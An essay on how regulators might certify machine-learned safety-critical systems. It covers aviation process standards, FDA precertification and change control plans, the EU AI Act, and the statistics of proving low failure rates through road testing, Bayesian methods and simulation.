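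Such cases are rare, and critics of process certification accept that airliner software is very safe, but they doubt that anyone knows how much of that safety is due to the process. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, summarises the logic of the standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried", because developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done. He finds little evidence about which activities work, or that doing more of them at higher levels makes software safer. No public figures give the defect rate at the highest level of the airborne standard, so it cannot be compared with the rate at the next level down.

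The safety record cannot supply those figures. If 22,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year for ten years without a fatal software failure, the total would be 660 million hours. This would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below one in 220 million hours, but that limit is more than four times the permitted rate. The result would also cover the whole industry, which has experienced suppliers, cautious designs, backup systems and trained pilots, and an accident record cannot separate their effects from those of the standard. If engineers do not know why their methods have worked, they will have trouble predicting when those methods will stop working. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) considers possible explanations for the good record and warns that closer interaction and integration between aircraft systems will make certification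 harder.

The US National Research Council reached a similar view in its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems*. Its committee wanted developers to state their claims about a system explicitly, provide evidence for each claim, and have the expertise to do both. The committee considered a rigorous process essential for keeping the evidence intact, but did not accept the process itself as evidence of dependability.

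There is a credible theory of how the development process could affect failure rates in conventional software. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* explains that a bug causes a failure every time the software meets the same circumstances, so the chance lies in whether those circumstances arise. Careful work can make it more likely that the software has no dangerous bug at all, which is also a reason to favour simple guards. This argument does not help the runway detector, because its requirements allow it to miss the corners in up to 2 per cent of images. The company therefore has to measure how often the errors occur and whether they occur together.

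The past success of process standards is therefore weaker evidence that they will work for learned components than for conventional code. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised a related concern, telling Halldale that calling a system "AI" should not lower the level of control or understanding that certification requires.

### Certifying properties instead

The US Federal Aviation Administration worked with specialists from NASA and industry to draw up three "Overarching Properties" for certifying any product. These offer an alternative to a fixed list of activities, because developers could use any process if they convinced the authority that the product has all three properties. Intent means that the definition of what the product should do is correct and complete. Correctness means that the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating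 conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the definition requires has no unacceptable effect.

This would suit a field whose methods change every year, because a company with a better way to check its data could use it without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. But all three properties are hard to show for the runway detector. Intent is hard to establish because perception has no complete specification, and correctness can again mean only an agreed error rate. Innocuity may be the hardest, because no reviewer can trace a network's parameters back to requirements. The network might have learned to rely on the approach lights in front of a runway, which would help it find runways but could also lead it to mistake a similar row of lights along a road for one.

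Like safety cases, the properties also have the weakness that two inspectors could easily disagree about whether an argument is convincing. EASA's objectives reduce this problem by specifying more of the work, but companies may then concentrate on meeting the listed objectives.

### What the records add to a test result

Two of the main steps in learning assurance measure the product's performance, first on the developers' machines and then on the aircraft's computer. Defenders of the approach therefore have a good answer to the charge that it ignores the product. They can add that the measurements mean little without the records. A miss rate of 2 per cent is reassuring only if the test images were new to the network, the labels were right, and the version tested is the version installed. None of these conditions can be checked from the miss rate alone. EASA argues more broadly that a model's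 behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

Rushby agrees that standards focus too much on process, but adds that developers need some explicit process to keep requirements, evidence and product connected.

The argument supports requiring process evidence, but it does not show that such evidence is enough. If the runway company's records show that it used the final test set to choose among ten versions, the authority has a strong reason to disregard the published miss rate. Even perfect records would only let the authority believe the miss rate for conditions like those in the test images. It would still have to decide whether a 2 per cent miss rate is safe for this display and this pilot, and whether the next airport will look like the previous 40.

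## Approving the organisation and its future changes

A certificate covers one version of a product, but companies often retrain learned systems. Suppose the runway company photographs the 41st airport, retrains its network and corrects the taxiway error. The authority approved the old network, and the 2 per cent miss rate applies only to that network. When engineers change one function in conventional software, they can list the functions that depend on it and retest those. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so engineers cannot make such a list.

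A new network can have a lower average error rate than the old one and still make new errors. For example, the old network might miss the corners in 20 of 1,000 test images and the new one in 15. If the two sets of misses have only five images in common, the new network fails on ten images that the old one handled correctly, and all ten might come from the same airport.

Regulators usually review each significant change. The FDA generally requires a new submission when a company changes a device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This is cautious, but it gives a company a reason not to correct a known error if doing so would mean paying for another review.

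One way to reduce the work is to divide the certificate. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate assessments of the data, the training process and the model. If a developer retrained by the same method on new data, the process assessment could presumably stand while the other two were repeated. The model still needs its own assessment, as the paper's example of a program that detects malicious software shows. The training data passed a check for tampering, but the finished program detected none of the malicious software that the testers had disguised, against a target of 95 per cent.

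To avoid a full review of every version, regulators have tried approving the company or approving its changes before it makes them.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

In 2017 the FDA began a trial of company approval called the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes it as clearing medical software according to how much regulators trust its maker. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* lists the plan's four steps: the agency would appraise the company, decide whether a product needed review, carry out a shortened review if it did, and then follow the product's performance in use. Under the UN rules for automated driving, by contrast, an audit of the safety management system never replaces the assessment of the vehicle.

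Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA explains in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022), that the number was kept below ten because a US agency needs clearance from the White House budget office if it asks ten or more parties the same questions.

FDA staff met companies in person or remotely and spoke to software engineers, clinical staff, customer service and human resources. They wanted to measure what the agency called a culture of quality and organisational excellence. From these meetings, public comments and published research, they gathered 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a faulty release). The companies differed in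 maturity. Some could show that they followed their written procedures, while others could show that they had used their own figures to improve a device. The agency found such figures more informative than the procedures alone.

The figures are still hard to interpret. A company with few complaints may have a good product, or it may make complaining difficult. Frequent rollbacks could mean careless testing or a quick response to problems. The FDA had not set criteria before the first appraisals, and it found the results not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. When reviewers tried using appraisals in place of some of the usual paperwork, short summaries left them with more questions than answers. They needed either a full report or a bare statement that the company was precertified.

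The FDA concluded that it could not run the scheme under existing law. It could not require companies to supply the extra information, so it depended on volunteers. It had also limited the trial to the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device without an equivalent on the market, so there were few products to test. Under this route, any special conditions that the FDA set for a participant's device would also have applied to every later device that was substantially equivalent, including those from companies it had never appraised. The agency wanted Congress to authorise a new approach because its existing framework dated from 1976.

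The FDA also found that, for moderate-risk devices as a whole, appraising the company could not replace reviewing each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity. A new law would not change this finding. A company may be excellent at managing software releases and still choose the wrong patients for a study. The pilot was also based on the premise that consistent, rigorous processes produce safe and effective software, but it had too few devices to test this.

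Companies change, just as products do. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, while the pilot was running, and Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt in 2023. In both cases, an approval based on the company's people and habits would have needed another review.

### Approving changes in advance

Congress chose a narrower scheme in December 2022, when it passed a law letting the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts a plan should contain, and the current version, issued in August 2025, keeps them. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan can face seizure of the device or an injunction.

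The first part describes and specifies each modification. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the update must achieve. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays of patients with feeding tubes and flags any image where the tube seems to be in the wrong place, so that a radiologist can read it sooner. The plan allows the maker to retrain the program to find more misplaced tubes and to extend it to other X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the plan raises the share of misplaced tubes the program finds from 85 to 90 per cent. The protocol would set out who decides where each tube really was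 and how to keep the test images away from the developers. The impact assessment might cover the risk that a more sensitive program raises more false alarms, which would delay other urgent X-rays, and refer to a limit on false alarms in the protocol.

The maker collects new images, retrains the program as planned and reaches 90 per cent. Results on the new X-ray machines are statistically equivalent to those on the old ones. The maker can release the new version without asking the FDA again, after updating the labelling and recording the change.

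If the maker uses the same images to teach the program to recognise a collapsed lung, it needs a new submission before it can sell that version, because the plan did not mention collapsed lungs. This applies even if the program recognises them as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, since a different condition may need a different standard of accuracy and different evidence of which answers are right.

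A planned change can also need a new submission if how the change is made departs from the plan. In another FDA example, a maker of software for ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer), so that version needs a new submission.

A change plan therefore requires much less trust than Pre-Cert would have. The FDA approves the type of change, the test and the pass mark in advance, so it only has to trust the company to run the test honestly and competently. The choice of comparison matters, though, because if a plan let each version be two percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could lose twenty points without any of them failing. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the maker compares the update with the original device, which prevents this.

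### A real update

Fibresolve is a program that reads CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another type of network, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. A change plan can therefore cover more than retraining on extra data. Fibresolve's developers compared the two versions on the same 300 patients (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*).

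| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared, out of 217 | 188 | 191 |

The versions disagreed about ten patients, and these totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the gains as modest and not statistically significant, but the plan only required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one.

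That margin is generous for a program that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease. Measured sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. If the new version had found three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 1.2, and the update would still have passed this comparison. It might have failed the plan's other requirement to meet the original device's targets again, including a sensitivity significantly above 30 per cent.

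Reusing the same patients made the comparison precise and cheap, but their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test also cannot show how well either version would work with newer scanners or with changes in who is referred for a scan. The results would become less reliable each time a later version was tested on the same 300 people. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data.

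### Few plans, and little about monitoring

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The samples differ, so the two figures don't establish a trend, but plans are uncommon in both. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why more companies don't use them.

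Outsiders can learn only part of what the plans contain. Dabek's team searched public documents for four elements (the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be told) and found all four in 72 per cent of cases. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 devices and found no mention in their public summaries of continuous performance monitoring or of a decline in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans are confidential and may include both, but a hospital that relies on the summary cannot tell whether anyone would notice if the program got worse.

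### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines an assessment of the organisation with one of the product. Providers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reporting and changes. They must also prepare technical documentation describing each system, its data and its test results.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, who checks all this depends on what the system is used for. For most stand-alone systems, such as those that assess job applicants or credit, the provider checks its own work. Systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards. AI in a product such as a medical device is assessed under that product's procedure, which for most diagnostic software involves a notified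 body. That body may examine the training data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, ask for access to the model.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore plan changes in advance, much as in the United States, and the two updates to the feeding-tube program would probably be treated the same way under both systems. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be, and that EU medical device law has no direct equivalent. A provider might write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy", which could cover almost anything. A notified body can object to that wording, but where the provider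 assesses itself, it writes the plan, approves it and later decides whether an update falls within it.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems, because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. Until then, a medical device that uses machine learning has to meet only the existing European device rules on these points.

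Sources differ on whether machinery must comply with the AI Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that a provisional deal in May exempted machinery from complying with both. The National Law Review, describing the final amendment, still lists machinery among the products covered by the AI Act's product rules. In either case, machine makers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation first, because it applies from January 2027.

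### Letting the maker judge

Approving a company, or letting it test its own updates, leaves part of the judgement to the party with the most to gain from a favourable result. An engineer who has worked on an update for six months may have to decide whether a blurred X-ray belongs in the test set, or whether an odd result is a labelling mistake. Even without fraud, a series of defensible decisions like these can turn a failure into a pass.

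The US Federal Aviation Administration lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure, according to a later congressional investigation.

The FDA recently had to decide how much weight to give a company's record. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, asked it to exempt several kinds of image-reading program from review before sale. A company would qualify if it already had clearance for a similar product and put in place a plan for monitoring, transparency and training (Federal Register, 2025). Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that the United States could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that regulation was keeping useful software from them. The Radiological Society of North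 America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would admit entirely new products, not just updates.

The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. In a letter quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it wrote, "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient". (A 510(k) clearance means that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.) The agency had looked at all the clearances it gave over several years for one type of image-reading software. It had put every application on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results, although many of the companies already had an authorised product. This is good evidence that experienced companies still need review. Experience may still reduce mistakes, because the letter, as Carey reports it, does not compare these companies' mistakes with those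 of newcomers.

Supporters of company approval reply that the company is still supervised. Auditors inspect it, it must report incidents, and the regulator can withdraw its approval. Withdrawal may be a stronger threat than it is under product certification, since a company that loses its approval could lose the right to update everything it sells.

Audits can fail badly when the company controls what the auditor sees. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. French inspectors discovered in 2010 that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. EU law now requires unannounced audits of the makers of riskier devices at least once every five years. These help, but an auditor who arrives without warning at a software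 company will still mostly see records that the company wrote.

Reporting works only if someone notices the error. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a year to check feeding tubes, and 30 show a misplaced tube. If an update reduces the share that the program finds from 90 to 80 per cent, it will flag 24 instead of 27. No hospital would notice three missing flags in a year, and since a radiologist eventually reads every image, most of them would cause a delay but no reportable injury. Across 200 hospitals, the program would miss 600 more misplaced tubes a year. The drop would be obvious only if the hospitals recorded where each tube really was and the maker collected the results. For some tasks, the right answer is not available. The FDA noted in its letter that a doctor often cannot tell without a biopsy whether software has raised a false alarm on a screening mammogram. Limits on monitoring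 after sale were among its reasons for refusing the petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Frequent reports, such as Tesla's monthly ones, shorten the delay in reporting but cannot include errors that nobody has detected.

Regulators withdraw approval after patients or drivers have been exposed to the fault. Withdrawing it from a whole company is also harder than withdrawing it from one product, because doing so may affect hospitals that depend on the company's other, sound devices. Regulators' reluctance to take this step makes the threat of withdrawal a weaker deterrent than it appears.

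Software allows a safeguard that implants did not. An outside body could keep a set of test images that the company never sees and run every new version on it before release. This would take hours rather than months, and would catch an update that passed only because the company made convenient choices about its test data. Someone would have to pay for new images each year, and the body would have to withhold detailed results from the company.

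## Whether a whole system can be shown safe enough before it is used

Testing on a hidden set of images could show that an update had made a product worse, but not that the whole product was safe enough to launch. Many engineers doubt that anyone can show this for a learned system, and they give four reasons: the tests would take too long, the world contains situations that no test set includes, the product keeps changing, and a theorem rules out a perfect certifier. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

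### How long a failure-free test must run

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence chooses *n* so that a system at the tolerable limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

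This formula gave the 15,000 failure-free approaches for Pai's sign detector. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The length of the test therefore depends almost entirely on the target.

| Tolerable limit | Failure-free record needed | Time with 100 units running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| A robot cell's stopping function fails 1 time in 100 | 300 stops | 3 minutes, at one stop a minute |
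| An aircraft system has a major failure once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 4 months |
| Cars have one fatality in 92 million miles, the US rate for human drivers in 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years, at 25 miles per hour |
| An aircraft system has a catastrophic failure once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,420 years |

A single unit would have to be tested for 342,000 years to show that it meets the catastrophic-failure target, whereas a factory can test its stopping function in a morning. The statistical argument against certifying whole systems therefore applies only to systems whose failures must be extremely rare.

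Kalra and Paddock calculated the figure of 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that a car is safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, had made the same case for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

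They also examined a popular shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Rarer bugs take longer to find, so the shortcut saves little time. Testing faster than real time helps if the system seldom acts. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is 1.3 years. Flight controls act ten times a second or more, so tests of that length would save no time.

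In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor begins with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 10,000, and about a 1 per cent chance of running for another million. A clean record supports predictions about a period of similar length, but regulators usually want to know about one thousands of times longer.

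This arithmetic is sound, but it limits only what testers can show, and a product may be much safer than they can show it to be. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) illustrates the difference with aircraft. If tests showed only that each critical system fails catastrophically no more than once in 10,000 hours, then with 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that limit would allow 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their conclusion but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence its makers can collect.

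### An open world and a changing product

The National Academies describe many uses of machine learning as "open worlds", where a system will meet new kinds of object, vehicle or disease even within its operational design domain. Any set of test scenarios will leave some of these out. Test driving on real roads partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to list the situations in advance.

For example, a car might encounter a million kinds of rare situation, each once in 10 billion miles. If it makes a fatal error in 100 of those kinds, it will have a fatal failure about once in 100 million miles. A long enough road test would measure that rate correctly, although most of the 100 dangerous kinds would never come up. Fixing the errors is much harder, because each time engineers correct one that caused a crash, the failure rate falls by only 1 per cent of its original value.

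A failure rate measured in testing applies only to future driving that resembles the test. A car might fail once per million miles in clear weather and 50 times per million in fog. If 1 per cent of its test miles were foggy, it would fail about 1.5 times per million miles in the test. In a new city where 10 per cent of its miles were foggy, it would fail 5.9 times per million. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, therefore keeps a separate failure probability for each situation. A regulator could weight those probabilities by how often each situation is expected in the new city. This requires enough miles in fog to measure the failure rate there, and it can't account for situations that occur only in the new city.

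The National Academies also conclude that developers of such systems must keep collecting data on new phenomena, retraining the model and changing how it responds. An open world thus forces the product to change, and each change makes evidence from earlier versions less applicable to the current one. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If every update reset the count, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged, including known errors, for more than 16 months to collect 275 million miles.

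Retraining can introduce new errors, so the new version should not simply inherit all the old miles. But resetting the count to zero is too strict if there are good reasons to think the new version is no worse. How much of the old record should count is partly a statistical question, and the Bayesian methods described below can help to answer it.

### The theorem against perfect certifiers

The logical objection applies even to a certifier with unlimited time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure that examines a system's description can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep to a fixed goal forever. The paper is about AI agents, but the proof is easy to restate for a car.

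No procedure can correctly judge the safety of every possible car. For any computer program, someone could build a car that drives normally while running the program in the background, but accelerates into the nearest wall if the program ever finishes. The car is safe only if the program never finishes, so a procedure that could correctly judge every car could also tell whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

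Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, adds that for a rule such as "never perform this action", anyone who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule. One example in the paper is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying that program would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

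These proofs are correct, but they rule out a procedure that can judge every possible program, which a certifier does not need. An aviation authority judges one design at a time and can refuse any design it cannot analyse. The theorem does not apply to procedures that may leave some cases undecided. It also concerns programs with unlimited memory and running time, whereas a typical image-recognition network performs a fixed number of calculations on each image and then stops. Any obstacle the theorem posed to certification would also apply to conventional autopilots, which authorities have certified for decades.

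*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) conjectures that any rules requiring uniform guarantees about certain properties of AI systems would be structurally impossible to satisfy. Its author cautions that they are not a specialist in AI safety and leaves the question open. The UN rules for automated driving require only that one type of vehicle be free of unreasonable risk in stated conditions, so they do not require such a guarantee.

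The theorem does not rule out checking a finite system exhaustively, which is possible in principle, but the check can be impractically large. The number of possible frames from SMIRK's camera, even in 256 shades of grey, has about 869,000 digits. A time limit likewise makes every program checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs an always-correct checker must work for nearly as long as the limit allows. The logical objection therefore becomes mainly a practical problem of size. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. A regulator can also reduce their number by accepting only designs that it knows how to analyse, though it will then reject some safe ones.

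### Combining a road test with earlier evidence

The 3/*p* formula leaves out what was known about the car before the test, even though its makers have simulated it, tested its parts and perhaps built safeguards around them. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to include such knowledge.

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. An assessor can rarely justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and convenient assumptions can make the result too optimistic. In the conservative version, the assessor needs to justify only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver." The method then uses the set of starting probabilities that fits this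 statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the aim is to show that the car's fatality rate is no worse than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In the worst case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and a 10 per cent chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than one. Now it drives 69 million miles without a fatality. The safer car would do this with a probability of 0.99, and the more dangerous one with a probability of 0.47. The probability that the car meets the target is then

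(0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95.

The test is a quarter as long as RAND's. The saving comes from the starting confidence, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Fatality-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
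| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident does not need the test, so the question is where that confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from relatively simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. But on a street, no simple safeguard can reliably detect the pedestrians that a network misses. The method therefore reduces test driving least where engineers have no simple safeguard and most need the help. One of the researchers who developed it acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

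The method can also be much stricter than RAND's. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 43 fatalities whose makers want to claim a fatality rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers. RAND's approach requires about 5 billion miles of driving, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90 per cent confidence at the start. No amount of driving can justify a claim that the car is safer than the level named in the original statement.

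The researchers extend the method to updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own, or roughly five weeks at Waymo's pace. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, the new version needs 170 million miles, or about ten months. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city that is probably as safe as the old one. Makers therefore have a practical reason to invest in comparing versions, since a small doubt about the update adds millions of miles to the driving required.

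### Simulation and near misses

Simulated miles cost far less than miles driven on the road. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but they point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the rules for deciding whether a result was correct. For example, a simulator that misrepresents how headlights reflect from a wet road will repeat that mistake over another billion miles.

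A simulator is most useful for concentrating tests on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the car must hit no more than one in 1,000 such pedestrians. A tester would need to drive 300 million miles on the road to meet 3,000 of them, but a simulator can run 3,000 cases in a day. The calculation depends on knowing how often the situation occurs on real roads and how pedestrians behave in it, and it covers only that situation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite calls for a stronger statistical basis for such testing, including rules on when to stop.

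Near misses are another substitute, because they happen much more often than crashes. If a fleet had 1,000 near misses for every fatal crash, testers could measure its near-miss rate within a few hundred thousand miles. To estimate the fatal crash rate, they would still have to know the ratio, and one derived from human drivers may be wrong for a learned system. People have near misses when they are tired or distracted, but a network might drive for months without one and then fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

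Some developers have counted disengagements, the times a human driver takes over during testing. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning but not for supporting safety claims. The rate can fall because the car has improved, or because its drivers trust it more and intervene less.

Even good records of close calls are hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking to decide whether it was necessary. Many logs also record that the monitor was wrong but not which kind of error it made. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed hazards, which have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors using such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions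 even when they try to be cautious.

### Releasing the product gradually

A company can also launch with few vehicles and add more as safe operation accumulates, so that few are on the road while the product's safety is most uncertain. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues call this practice confidence bootstrapping, regard it as inevitable, and offer a conservative Bayesian method for limiting its risk.

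Gradual release limits the harm from a bad product more than it reduces the chance that the product is bad. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a car with a million failure-free miles and no other evidence in its favour a 1 in 275 chance of reaching 275 million miles without a failure. The chance is the same whether the company expands in one step or in a hundred. But a company that expands in small steps can stop after the first failure, before thousands of other cars meet the same situation.

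Bishop's 2013 paper takes the reasoning further. Engineers can correct a software fault throughout a fleet once they understand it, so a fault may cause only a limited number of failures over the fleet's life. If operation stops during each repair, the expected number of accidents is at most

*N* × *a* ÷ *f*,

where *N* is the number of dangerous faults, *a* the chance that a dangerous failure causes an accident, and *f* the chance that engineers successfully correct the fault after a failure. Bishop's example is an aircraft system with one such fault, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident because pilots and backup systems usually cope, and a 1 in 10 chance of a successful repair. The limit is 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the average over five years of sales is 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation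 target. Without repairs, it would be about 100 per billion.

Bishop's assumptions suit a well-tested conventional program better than a machine-learned driving system. If a driverless car has 100 dangerous faults, one dangerous failure in ten causes an accident, and half of the repairs succeed, the limit is 20 accidents. Bishop also assumes that repairs add no new faults, which is hard to guarantee after retraining. He acknowledges that early users may bear a higher risk than later ones. Passengers can perhaps accept this risk for themselves, but pedestrians are exposed to it without their consent.

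### Lower targets and less severe harms

Some systems do not need such demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues mention vehicles for farms and industrial sites, where the public is absent and a failure need not be fatal. If one failure in 1,000 miles is tolerable, 3,000 failure-free miles are enough, and strong earlier evidence reduces this to under 1,000. For more dangerous products, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict target at first. They see this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

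Regulators can also measure common harms before rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, five million miles would produce about 6 crashes instead of 20. If Waymo's cars actually crashed as often as human drivers, a result that low would occur only about once in 5,000 tries. The study covered roughly 50 million miles, so its finding of fewer crashes is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a system can have fewer minor collisions without having fewer deaths, because the two often have different causes.

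### What Waymo's fleet has shown

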